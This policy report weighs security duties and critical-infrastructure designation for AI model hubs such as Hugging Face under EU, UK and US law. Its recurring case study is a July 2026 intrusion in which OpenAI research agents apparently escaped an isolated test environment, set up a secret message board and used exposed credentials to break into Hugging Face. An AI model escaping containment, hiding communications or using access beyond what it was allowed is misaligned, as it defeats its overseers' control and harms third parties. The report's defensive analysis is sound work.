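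NIS2 requires a cloud provider to manage the risks to its systems with measures that include incident handling, backups, supply chain security, access control and strong login methods. Senior managers must approve these measures. A large provider counts as "essential", and the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the medium-sized providers that count as "important", the figures are €7 million or 1.4%.

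A cloud provider is supervised by only one member state, normally the one where it makes most of its cybersecurity risk decisions. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris, so France would probably supervise it. NIS2 is a directive, which binds companies only through national law, and France was among the many countries that missed the October 2024 deadline to pass that law. The start date of Hugging Face's duties therefore depends on the French act and its transition periods.

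EU officials could also examine hubs as a group. NIS2 lets national authorities work with the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to jointly assess the risks in a critical technology supply chain. They could assess the supply of AI models this way without designating any entity, although the assessment alone would not bind a hub.

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed targeted changes to NIS2 and a new Cybersecurity Act that focuses more on risky suppliers. A November 2025 proposal would let companies report an incident once through a single EU portal instead of separately under several laws. None of these proposals singles out model hubs or changes a hub's duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

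NIS2 mostly does not cover malicious uploads, because someone who opens an account and posts a harmful model has not broken into the hub's systems. Uploads fall mainly under the Digital Services Act, which requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to act on credible reports. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to search for such content, so Hugging Face's routine scanning of every upload goes beyond what the Act requires.

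### The Cyber Resilience Act: hosts, stewards and manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products rather than services. It sets security requirements for hardware and software that companies sell or otherwise supply in the EU as part of a business. Most of the requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and exploited flaws since 11 September 2026.

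Lawmakers deliberately exempted platforms that only host software. According to the Act's preamble, hosting software in an open repository, including through a package manager, does not by itself count as supplying it on the market. A host has a seller's duties only if it also supplies the package as part of its own business. This protects both PyPI and Hugging Face.

The Act also created a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The Python Software Foundation is the kind of body lawmakers had in mind. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report serious incidents that affect the systems it provides for developing the software, but it can't be fined. The article on stewards applies only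 from December 2027.

| What Hugging Face does | Probable role | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stores other people's models and code | Host | Nothing for hosting alone |
| Maintains free libraries that other companies build into products | Steward, or possibly manufacturer | A steward's lighter duties, or the full set |
| Sells software to customers | Manufacturer | Secure design, security updates and reporting |

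The middle row is uncertain because of how Hugging Face makes money. The preamble counts free software as commercial if its maker uses it as a platform for selling other services. Hugging Face's download library is free, but it connects developers to a hub that sells storage and computing. The company could argue that the library works well for people who never pay. If regulators disagreed, Hugging Face would count as a manufacturer of one of the most widely used tools in AI.

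It is also unclear whether a model counts as a product. The Act defines software as computer code, which describes a pickle file or a repository with Python scripts much better than a safetensors file of numbers. A developer who builds the model into a program clearly supplies software, and from December 2027 that developer must take care that outside components, including free ones, don't compromise the product's security. If the dictation firm sold its program in the EU, it would have to check the speech model, even if the laboratory and the hub were both exempt.

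This arrangement makes sense for a free package maintained by one volunteer, because people might otherwise stop publishing. It works less well when a hub is tampered with, because thousands of firms would each have to check a file that the hub could have protected once.

### DORA: critical to banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. It also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology providers as critical. They consider how a large failure at the provider would affect financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, and how easily those firms could switch.

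The authorities' first list, published in November 2025, named 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no model hub. Each designated provider has a lead overseer that can demand information, inspect the provider and recommend changes. The recommendations are not binding, but if a provider ignores them, supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its services.

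The method for choosing these providers could easily miss a hub. Supervisors rely on registers in which each financial firm lists its contracts for technology services. A bank that pays Hugging Face to run a model would list that contract. If the bank's developers download a free model, there may be nothing to list, however much the bank depends on it. A hub's files can also reach the bank through a cloud provider's catalogue, and then the cloud provider's name may be the only one that stands out in the register. To find out how much banks depend on hubs, supervisors would have to ask the banks.

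### The United Kingdom's current rules and the Bill

British rules date from 2018 and derive from the EU law that NIS2 replaced. BCS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) explains that they cover operators of essential services, such as water and energy companies, and "relevant digital service providers". These providers are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services, so whether the rules cover a hub again depends on whether it counts as a cloud service. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, supervises the digital providers.

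The government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the duties will begin in phases after the Bill passes, and that the government will consult on some of the technical thresholds.

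UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as first introduced, would make it somewhat easier to classify a hub as a cloud service. It defines a cloud service as one that gives broad remote access to a shared pool of networks, servers, software or storage, which can grow with demand and which customers can use on demand and by self-service. Hugging Face's paid services seem to meet every part of this definition, and because it names storage and software, it helps to cover the repositories too. The rules would apply to companies based abroad but not to micro or small businesses, so a small volunteer hub would not be covered.

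The Bill would also regulate data centres, which the American witnesses wanted treated as a separate sector. The threshold is 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts for a centre that serves only its owner's business. It doesn't depend on the number of users, so these rules would not cover a hub that rents its servers, however important the hub is.

The power to designate critical suppliers is more flexible. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025) announced plans for this power, and clause 12 of the Bill sets it out. As introduced, the clause lets a regulator designate a company that directly supplies an organisation it supervises and relies on computer systems to do so. The regulator must believe that an incident at the supplier could disrupt the regulated service, and that the disruption would likely have a significant impact on the economy or daily life.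 Designation brings the supplier into the regime, but later regulations would set most of its specific duties.

The word "directly" could make a hub hard to designate. The hospital buys its dictation program from the firm, so the hub is not its direct supplier, and a health regulator could more easily designate the firm. A hub comes closer to being a direct supplier if a regulated cloud company serves models straight from it, or if a hospital pays Hugging Face to run one. Regulators may also see no need to designate a hub that already counts as a cloud service, because it has duties anyway. Under the Bill, a company designated as a critical supplier for a service is no longer a relevant digital service provider for that service.

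Ministers would also gain the power to direct a regulated company to act when a threat to its systems put national security at risk, which American officials cannot do. In an intrusion like the one in July, the government could order a reluctant hub to take a step such as suspending downloads.

The July intrusion seems to have influenced the debate, or at least ministers now worry about the same kind of event. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the regime could deal with loss of control over AI, including the reporting of near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details will come in later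 regulations. Howse (2026) adds in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the House of Lords National Resilience Committee found that the Bill fell short of the necessary security standards and urged ministers to regulate more organisations.

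### If the July intrusion happened again

Suppose agents break into Hugging Face over a weekend in December 2026, as they did in July, and the company discovers the break-in at 09:00 on Monday. The agents have read private datasets, copied source code and taken company credentials, but nobody has found an altered public model. The table shows what Hugging Face would have to report.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would it apply? |
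|---|---|---|---|
| US: CIRCIA | CISA | 09:00 Thursday, once the rule is in force | Not yet; reporting is voluntary |
| US: state breach laws | Affected residents and often state officials | Varies; 30 days for residents in New York and California | Only if the agents took certain kinds of personal information |
| EU: NIS2 | The national authority, probably France's | Warning by 09:00 Tuesday, fuller report by 09:00 Thursday, final report within a month after that | Very likely, if the French duties are in force |
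| EU: GDPR | The data protection authority, probably France's | 09:00 Thursday | If personal data was involved and people face a risk |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | A national response team and ENISA | Warning by 09:00 Tuesday, fuller report by 09:00 Thursday, final report within a month after that | Only if Hugging Face is the manufacturer of an affected product |
| UK: current security rules | The Information Commissioner | 09:00 Thursday | Probably not |
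| UK: data protection law | The Information Commissioner | 09:00 Thursday | If personal data was involved and people face a risk |
| UK: the Bill | The Information Commissioner and the National Cyber Security Centre | 09:00 Tuesday, then 09:00 Thursday | Not yet; very likely once in force |

In the United States, then, the world's largest hub could suffer the same intrusion again without having to tell the federal cybersecurity agency. It would still have a reason to report it, since Mascellino notes that a federal programme can protect voluntary reports from disclosure. If Nvidia already owned Hugging Face and decided that the intrusion was material to its shareholders, it would have to tell them within four business days of deciding. But an intrusion without visible damage might well not be material for a company of Nvidia's size.

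The EU would require the most. Under the detailed NIS2 rules for cloud services, an incident is significant if somebody appears to have maliciously compromised the confidentiality of customers' data, even if the service never went down. The agents' reading of private datasets would meet that test. The provider can keep its first warning to the authority short, mainly saying that the incident looks malicious and whether it might affect other countries. The fuller report adds an initial assessment of the damage, and the final one covers the likely cause and the repairs. The provider must also notify users whom the incident is likely to harm.

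The Cyber Resilience Act is the hardest to apply. It treats an incident as severe if it could lead to malicious code in a product, and in July an agent proposed a change to private source code. Hugging Face would struggle to justify not reporting the attempt if that code belonged to software it sells, but the duty might not apply if the code only ran the website. The Act didn't require a report at the time, because manufacturers' reporting duties began in September.

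Current British law would probably not require a security report on the July intrusion. Under the Information Commissioner's thresholds, a breach of confidentiality must affect more than 15,000 British users or cause other serious harm, and the intrusion reached a limited set of private data. The Bill sets a lower test. Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as covering incidents "capable of having an adverse effect" on the security of systems, and administrator-level access across several clusters clearly meets that test.

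After its full report under the Bill, Hugging Face would have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and keep them informed, according to Business Quarter. It could feasibly do this for the owners of private datasets. It would be much harder if the agents had altered a public model, because people can download one without an account, and the hub would have no contact details for them.

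All these deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Kroll's *Regulatory Cliff Edge* warns that organisations with poor monitoring of AI agents may not notice a breach for days or weeks. Hugging Face took about two days to notice its breach in July, so an on-time first report on Tuesday would still have arrived about three days after the agents got in. The company published its first account that Thursday, roughly when the 72-hour reports would have been due. Faster reporting could have warned other potential targets, but it would not have interrupted the attack.

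### What OpenAI would have to report

The same intrusion would place few clear duties on OpenAI. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists five overlapping EU laws for companies that provide or use agents and notes that the duties depend on what the agent does, where it operates and who uses it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Stolen test records and credentials don't obviously qualify. The duty also concerns models on the market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never put on the market. If member states treated hubs as critical infrastructure, a developer whose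 agents seriously disrupted one might have to report it, but only if the disruption was also irreversible.

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. California could argue that OpenAI's agents fit that description because they set up a secret message board and broke out of a test environment. OpenAI could answer that escaping is not deceiving, and that the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion, so a 15-day deadline would have run until 4 August.

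The hub would have to report the break-in to European authorities within a day, while the company that started the agents might not have to report anything. Britain's plan for reporting near misses could narrow that gap if the later regulations cover developers as well as the essential services the Bill was written to protect.

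## Which duties could be placed on hubs, and what would each have prevented?

Existing law mostly requires hubs to manage their risks but lets them choose how. A regulator could instead require specific measures, as could a large customer in a contract. The table defines seven such measures, worded so that an auditor could check whether a hub meets them. The time limits are illustrative. A "covered" model or dataset is one that many people depend on, by whatever measure the rule uses.

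| Duty | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Strong login and short-lived tokens | Everyone who can change a covered artifact logs in with a hardware key or passkey. The hub refuses changes made with a token more than an hour old. |
| Automatic revocation | When a working hub token turns up in a public upload or a scanning service's report, the hub cancels it within five minutes without waiting for the owner. |
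| Isolated processing | Programs that open uploads run on temporary machines that hold no reusable credentials and can't reach internal systems, apart from one channel for returning results. |
| Signing | Each new version of a covered artifact has a signature over all its files, from an identity the publisher registered beforehand. The hub's download software rejects a version without one. |
| Incident reporting | The hub tells an authority about a break-in within 24 hours of discovering it. It publishes a notice of any harmful artifact, in a standard format, within the same time. |
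| Independent testing | Once a year an outside team tries to get from an ordinary upload to other people's repositories. The hub publishes a summary and the date it fixed each serious problem. |
| Outside copies | The hub sends the digest of every new file to a log that another organisation runs. A third party keeps full copies of covered artifacts, which the hub's staff can't alter. |

### Publishers' accounts and tokens

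The 2024 registry principles already include most of the first two duties. Cable and Steindler recommend phishing-resistant logins for maintainers of critical packages and, at their highest level, short-lived tokens.

npm has been moving in this direction. In October 2025, GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) cut the default life of a new write token from 30 days to seven and set a maximum of 90, where there had been none. Tokens that bypass the second login factor can no longer change account settings, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), and GitHub aims to stop them from publishing directly in January 2027.

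Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes two-factor login, and the hub also offers short-lived tokens, but publishers can still upload with a stored write token. Hugging Face says organisations on its paid Team and Enterprise plans can require fine-grained tokens and have an administrator approve each one. Access to the strictest controls therefore depends on a publisher's plan rather than on how many people use its models.

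Google funded PyPI's system for short-lived tokens, and the security company Trail of Bits did much of the work, according to PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023). Hugging Face has already built its own system, so publishers would bear most of the remaining cost. Hardware keys are fairly cheap. In 2022 Google offered 4,000 of them to maintainers of critical PyPI projects, which would have cost about $120,000 at a retail price of about $30 each.

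Changing a release process is more trouble. On npm, short-lived tokens work with only a few build services and can't publish a new package for the first time, according to the security company Socket. npm says they also don't yet work from publishers' own build machines. Hugging Face accepts custom build systems, which matters for a large laboratory that trains and releases models on its own machines.

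Exposed tokens are common enough to justify automatic revocation. GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* gives a rate of 114 tokens per million commits, though some may be repeats or no longer work. Hugging Face already revokes any working token that someone reports, and it gives the same reply whether or not the token was real, so thieves can't test stolen tokens by reporting them.

Hugging Face has been less strict with leaked tokens it finds itself. When it began scanning every upload with a tool from Truffle Security, it emailed users about confirmed secrets and asked them to act. It can tell immediately whether one of its own tokens works, so cancelling the token as well should take little engineering. The owner's programs would stop until they had a new token, but this disruption would be much less harmful than a stolen model repository.

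GitHub's secret scanning already helped Rust's package registry revoke exposed tokens quickly, but Alpha-Omega reports that attackers still had time to use a token before it was revoked. The registry added short-lived tokens for that reason.

### The hub's own servers

The 2024 principles don't cover isolating the machines that open uploaded files, probably because most package registries have less need to open those files. The closest equivalent is SLSA Level 3, which requires isolated builds. The detailed NIS2 rules for cloud services require providers to segment their networks, test their security and arrange independent reviews, but leave them a lot of freedom in how they do so.

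Hugging Face published a list of repairs after the July intrusion, but the list omits what an auditor would most want to know, which is whether processing machines still hold credentials that work on other systems. An auditor could test this by uploading a harmless file that looks for credentials and tries to contact an internal server.

There is no public estimate of what isolation would cost a hub. Hugging Face processes new datasets all day and temporary machines take time to start, so it would probably need to keep a pool of machines ready. Some datasets can't be previewed until their scripts fetch data from other sites. The hub could stop showing those previews, which would annoy some visitors but avoid giving a stranger's script internet access.

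Independent testing has more precedents. The 2024 principles include periodic infrastructure reviews but leave publication optional. SecurityWeek reported that Packagist, the registry for PHP, planned a thorough audit of its code. The EU's DORA requires the more important financial firms to test their live systems with realistic simulated attacks at least every three years.

Hugging Face said in July that outside specialists were investigating the intrusion and reviewing its security policies and procedures. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* quotes an almost identical statement from the company after the 2024 exposure of secrets on Spaces. Hugging Face didn't promise in either statement to publish the results. A policy review is also easier to pass than a test in which skilled people try to break in. Commercial tests of that kind usually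 cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, which Hugging Face can afford but a volunteer hub can't.

The 24-hour reporting deadline comes from NIS2 and the British Bill, and the public notices come from Level 3 of the principles. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion about three days after detecting it. In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the American reporting rule would cost industry about $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $4,400 for each of some 316,000 organisations. A company that suffers a serious break-in would spend far more than one that only reads the rules.

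### Files that outsiders can check

Standards bodies have mostly worked on how to sign a model rather than who must sign it. OpenSSF has a signing format, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a way to build tamper-proof records about models. Maven Central, the main Java registry, has long required a signature on every package.

Optional signing has a poor record. PyPI dropped its old signature feature in 2023 because few publishers used it and many signatures were impossible to verify. On Hugging Face, Jiang and colleagues found signed commits on fewer than 2% of models.

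A hub could instead make signing automatic. The publisher has already logged in to upload the model, so the hub could vouch for their identity to Sigstore, and the upload software could sign the files. But an intruder who controlled the hub might then be able to sign as any publisher. An identity from another company would be safer, so the duty requires publishers of covered models to use one that they registered beforehand.

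Signing a model takes little computing time. On a large server, a 262-gigabyte model takes under three minutes and a 2.3-terabyte one about half an hour, nearly all of it spent computing digests. Critics can reasonably object that AI software changes too quickly for a fixed signing rule. This objection is weaker if the duty falls on a handful of hubs, which can update their own upload and download tools, than if every AI library has to adapt.

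Getting users to check signatures is harder. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that even when a publisher such as NVIDIA signs its models, companies have to set up the checks by hand on the servers that run the models. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts. Without such a tool, or a check in the hub's own download software, a signing duty would produce millions of signatures that go unchecked.

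Keeping file digests outside the hub would take even fewer resources. If 3 million models had ten files each, a public log would need 30 million digests of 64 characters, or about 2 gigabytes. Cable and Steindler recommend a public log of registry events, and npm publishes one. The digests on Hugging Face's own website can't be relied on if its back end is compromised.

Full copies cost more. If the duty covered 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes each, storing the resulting 500 terabytes would cost about $10,000 a month at a typical cloud price of around $20 per terabyte a month, before staff and data transfer. The organisation keeping the copies would also need a way to delete files found to contain private or illegal material, although it could keep their digests.

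### The duties against four events

The next table gives untestable judgements about what might have happened. The malicious upload is the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter from May 2026, and the LiteLLM column refers to the March compromise. The judgements on the two package attacks assume that PyPI and npm had the same duties as a hub and that the packages were covered.

| Duty | Malicious upload | LiteLLM, March 2026 | TanStack, May 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
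|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong login and short-lived tokens | Would not have helped | Would have prevented | Would not have helped | Would not have helped |
| Automatic revocation | Would not have helped | Would not have helped | Would not have helped | Would have limited |
| Isolated processing | Would not have helped | Would not have helped | Would not have helped | Would have prevented |
| Signing | Would not have helped | Would have prevented | Would not have helped | Would not have helped |
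| Incident reporting | Would have limited | Would not have helped | Would not have helped | Would have limited |
| Independent testing | Would not have helped | Would not have helped | Would not have helped | Would have limited |
| Outside copies | Would not have helped | Would not have helped | Would not have helped | Would have limited |

In March, LiteLLM's attacker used a stolen long-lived token to upload directly to PyPI. A duty to accept only short-lived tokens would have blocked the upload, and a duty to require signatures would have led users' software to reject the unsigned package. Both conclusions hold only if the attacker, who had reached LiteLLM's build system through Trivy, could not have obtained a short-lived token or a signature there. PyPI warns that a weakness in a publisher's build process can be as bad as a stolen credential. The October attacker published a signed release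 through the build system, so neither duty would have helped against that attack. Revoking publicly exposed tokens would not have helped LiteLLM in March because the stolen token never appeared in public.

None of the seven duties would have stopped the TanStack attack. The project already used short-lived tokens, and its malicious packages had valid provenance. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) describes staged publishing, which keeps a new release private until a person approves it with a second login factor. This measure is not among the seven, but it would have had a better chance of stopping the attack because nobody had to approve TanStack's malicious versions.

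A human approval step can fail too, as it did at LiteLLM in October, and it slows down projects that release several times a day. Most model publishers release far less often, so adding this step to the first duty would burden them little.

The fake Privacy Filter got past almost every safeguard because its publisher didn't need to steal an account or break into a server. A stranger can log in securely and sign a malicious file under their own name. The victims ran a program by following instructions on the page, so a signature check in the download software might never have run. The hub could at least have warned some of them to change their passwords by promptly posting a public notice. Better scanning and harder-to-manipulate trending lists would have helped more.

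Isolation would have made the biggest difference in July. The agents got their first credentials from a server that processes datasets, and a properly isolated server would have had none worth taking. That would have closed the route they took, but the same agents had just broken out of OpenAI's isolated test environment, so they might have broken out of this server too or looked for another way in.

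A test that started from an uploaded dataset would probably have found the credentials on Hugging Face's servers. Independent testing is still rated only "would have limited" because somebody has to act on what the testers find. The attacks on Trivy in February and LiteLLM in October both began with weaknesses that a scanner or an employee had already spotted. The publication requirement is meant to make it embarrassing to leave such weaknesses unfixed.

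OpenAI confirms that its agents used other people's publicly exposed credentials in the attack. Automatic revocation could have cancelled the 14 tokens in a public dataset on the hub, but the agents could presumably have opened their own accounts. Requiring strong login for publishers of popular models gets a lower rating because no public evidence shows whether the tokens' owners had published popular models.

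Of the duties marked "would have limited" in the table, incident reporting has the weakest case, because Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time any reporting deadline began. If Hugging Face had reported the intrusion on 14 July instead of disclosing it on 16 July, users could have replaced their tokens two days earlier. An early report might also have helped identify the attacker. If it had included the addresses the attack came from, and an authority had passed them on, OpenAI could have recognised its own agents before 20 July.

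The July column also understates the value of signing and outside copies. The agents don't seem to have altered any public model, so a signature check would have found nothing wrong. Outside digests would have let anyone confirm that, instead of relying on Hugging Face's statement that it had found no evidence of tampering. If an intruder did want to replace models, these two duties would matter most, because only they could reveal an altered file after every other defence had failed.

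### All hubs, or only above a threshold?

The 2024 principles give the top 1% by downloads as an example threshold, which would cover 30,000 of the 3 million models on Hugging Face. npm required two-factor login for its high-impact projects first, while PyPI extended the requirement to everyone who publishes.

A download threshold makes sense for duties that require work from publishers, since a student uploading a course exercise shouldn't have to buy a hardware key. Isolated processing should apply regardless of downloads, because the dataset the agents used to get into Hugging Face was new and presumably had no users. Revocation, reporting and isolation protect the whole hub, so any exemption from them should depend on the hub's size and what it does. For example, a volunteer site that stores files without opening them doesn't need isolated processing.

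At least one publisher has already tried to escape a threshold. In July 2022 PyPI began telling maintainers of its top 1% of projects that they would need two-factor login. The maintainer of atomicwrites, a package with millions of downloads a month, deleted it and uploaded it again, hoping to lose the "critical" label. For a time, programs that had pinned an older version could no longer fetch it. A model publisher could avoid a threshold without breaking anything by splitting a model's users among several repositories. If the threshold were 100,000 downloads a month, four compressed versions with 30,000 each would all fall below it.

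An attacker might instead want to cross the threshold. Under a rule based on downloads, the fake Privacy Filter's inflated count could have made it a covered model. Its publisher could then have signed the files under an unfamiliar identity and displayed whatever mark of approval came with signing. Someone could also inflate the download count of a volunteer's model to burden the volunteer with extra duties.

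A count of dependents, the models and programs built on an artifact, is in some ways harder to manipulate than a download count, because creating a convincing project takes more work than repeating a download. But a publisher can still inflate the count by uploading hundreds of empty "derived" models. The count also misses most of a dataset's real dependents, because developers declare the training data for so few models.

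Suppose 40 laboratories each download a dataset of 600 recordings of doctors saying drug names, keep their own copies, and use it to train or test the speech models that hospitals rely on. The dataset might have only 40 downloads a year and no declared dependents, so no plausible threshold would cover it. But if somebody changed a few transcripts before the laboratories downloaded it, the error could reach thousands of hospitals.

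A hub can reduce these problems by counting distinct organisations instead of downloads, and by keeping an artifact covered for a year or two after that count falls. Users could also nominate datasets like the drug recordings, because the people who depend on a small dataset are often the only ones who know it matters. Digests take so little computation and storage that the hub could log them for every file from the start, whatever its popularity. This would at least preserve evidence of the original recordings if someone later discovered their importance.

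## Should governments designate hubs as critical infrastructure?

Designation is a government's formal decision that a company or sector is critical. Designation matters less than the term suggests, because the EU can impose security duties on a hub without designating it, and the United States can designate a hub without imposing any. Showing that hubs need better protection is therefore not enough to settle whether governments should designate them.

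### The argument for designation

The case rests on four premises:

1. Many organisations depend on a few hubs.
2. When a hub fails, people other than its owner bear most of the cost.
3. A hub can fix some weaknesses once that each of its users would otherwise have to deal with separately.
4. Voluntary improvements tend to come after a disaster.

The conclusion is that governments should designate the largest hubs and hold them to security standards.

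The first premise has the best support, since 200,000 companies use Hugging Face and its software looks for models there by default. The July intrusion illustrates the second on a small scale. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens. If each of its 18 million users had spent five minutes doing so, they would have lost 1.5 million hours in total, at no cost to Hugging Face. A hub loses customers and reputation after a bad breach, so it has some reason to invest in security. But it would not normally pay for the harm if an altered speech model wrote the wrong dose in a hospital's records, so it will probably spend less on prevention than the total harm would justify.

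The third premise is truer of prevention than of repair. In 2021 researchers found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java library that a huge number of programs use. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) estimates that fixing it took around 10% of companies' security effort for a year. The Java registry could offer a repaired version to everyone at once, but each company still had to find and replace its own copies. Similarly, a hub can isolate its servers once for all its users, but it can't remove a bad model from the machines of users who downloaded it.

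The history of package registries mostly supports the fourth premise. npm stopped running install scripts by default ten months after a worm exploited them. But PyPI required two-factor login without waiting for an attack, and Hugging Face introduced short-lived tokens a month before the July intrusion.

The fullest published case for designation concerns AI as a whole. *The Invisible Backbone*, released by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) on 6 August 2026, asks the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. It argues that AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their own property, but that this protection does not extend beyond each company. It also warns that so many systems run on a handful of models that one compromise could spread to everything built on them. Justice's announcement of the report, *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as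 Critical Infrastructure*, argues that AI's protection should not depend solely on voluntary corporate measures.

The group does not name model hubs, but its definition of the sector includes platforms that deploy and serve models at scale, which would plausibly cover Hugging Face. Two former federal officials interviewed for CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* also expect designation eventually, but they were talking about leading AI models, their developers and data centres. The case for designating hubs therefore mostly extends arguments that others have made about other parts of the industry.

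### Would a hub pass the American tests?

CISA proposed four tests for deciding whether something should be a critical sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation applies them to AI, and the table shows how they apply to hubs.

| CISA's test | How hubs do |
|---|---|
| The members provide a common function to the economy, government or society | Partly. Distributing models is a clear function, but one company does most of it |
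| Disruption would have a debilitating effect | Unproven. An outage probably would not; widespread tampering might |
| Existing rules don't manage the risk adequately | Yes in the United States, less clearly in the EU |
| Members would benefit from coordination with the government | Probably. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held evidence that the other needed |

Officials have turned down candidates with a better claim than hubs to be a separate sector. CISA suggested evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy, but President Biden added neither in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. Both reasons could apply to hubs, which fit within the information technology sector and share most of their weaknesses with package registries. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI faces unique threats,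 including poisoned training data and the theft of model weights. Poisoned data is a problem for hubs, but the theft of weights matters much less for models that anyone may download.

A hub does not need its own sector, however. According to CyberScoop, ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The realistic American proposal is therefore to add Hugging Face to the information technology sector, which would be quicker than creating a new sector and would also change less.

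### No known tampering, and plenty of copies

Opponents can point out that nobody has found a public model that the agents altered in July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since said the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages. Garrett's *Hugging Face Security Incident* also notes the lack of evidence of tampering. It recommends that companies keep better track of the AI files they use, though Garrett works for Sonatype, which sells tools for doing that.

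The reply is that the agents were looking for information about a test and had little reason to alter anyone's model. Luck has also limited the damage in other cases. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept the code from running, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governments also usually protect power grids without waiting for one to collapse.

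The objection still has some force. Before imposing expensive measures, a regulator should be able to describe the damage they would prevent, and there is no public case of a compromised hub harming a bank or a hospital. That is a reason to start with low-cost measures that would produce better evidence, such as an outside log of file digests.

A related objection, though one with no obvious advocate, is that hubs are replaceable. Chinese developers kept working after losing direct access to Hugging Face in 2023, and any famous model has thousands of copies. This weakens the case for designating a hub because of the harm an outage would cause, but it does little to weaken the case for duties that protect the integrity of files, since mirrors can also copy an altered model.

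### The burden on open research and small hubs

Publishing a model on Hugging Face takes only an account and an upload, so a student can do it as easily as a multinational. Hugging Face (2025) told the US government that its platform hosts work from startups, universities and companies such as Microsoft. If the law made a hub pay for damage caused by any upload, the hub would have good reason to turn away people it couldn't check. Mandatory identity checks would also exclude researchers who lack the right documents or have a legitimate reason to stay anonymous.

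*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter soon after the July intrusion urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not sign. The letter opposed a ban on models, so it doesn't show that these companies oppose security duties for hubs. According to OpenMined, leading supporters of open models also asked policymakers to treat open weights as strategic infrastructure. They were asking the government to support open models, which is different from asking it to regulate the hubs that store them.

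Most of the burden on research depends on how a government writes the duties. A hub can isolate the machines that open uploads without knowing who any of its users are. A law could also hold the hub responsible for its own servers and the uploader responsible for a malicious upload. Identity checks might have deterred whoever published the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter in May, but they do little against attackers who take over a genuine publisher's account. The objection that these duties would burden research is therefore strong against general identity checks and liability for uploads, but weak against duties covering the hub's back end.

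Compliance costs could also favour hubs with wealthy owners. A yearly penetration test costing $200,000 would barely affect a company that Nvidia has agreed to buy for $12.93 billion, but it could close a volunteer site that runs on $100,000 a year. Users would then have fewer alternatives to Hugging Face, which would make the original problem worse. Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), a joint statement from the bodies that run several package registries, already lists the EU's Cyber Resilience Act among the demands that add work for organisations with few resources.

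Size thresholds, which both NIS2 and the British Bill have, address much of this objection. Exempting small hubs carries some risk, because attackers can reach users through them too. But small hubs have fewer users, and a volunteer site that only stores files has less to secure.

### A list without the means to act on it

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it." He was discussing data centres. He thinks a separate sector for them could help if it made clear who was responsible and who would respond in a crisis. His criticism applies at least as well to hubs, which have attracted much less official attention.

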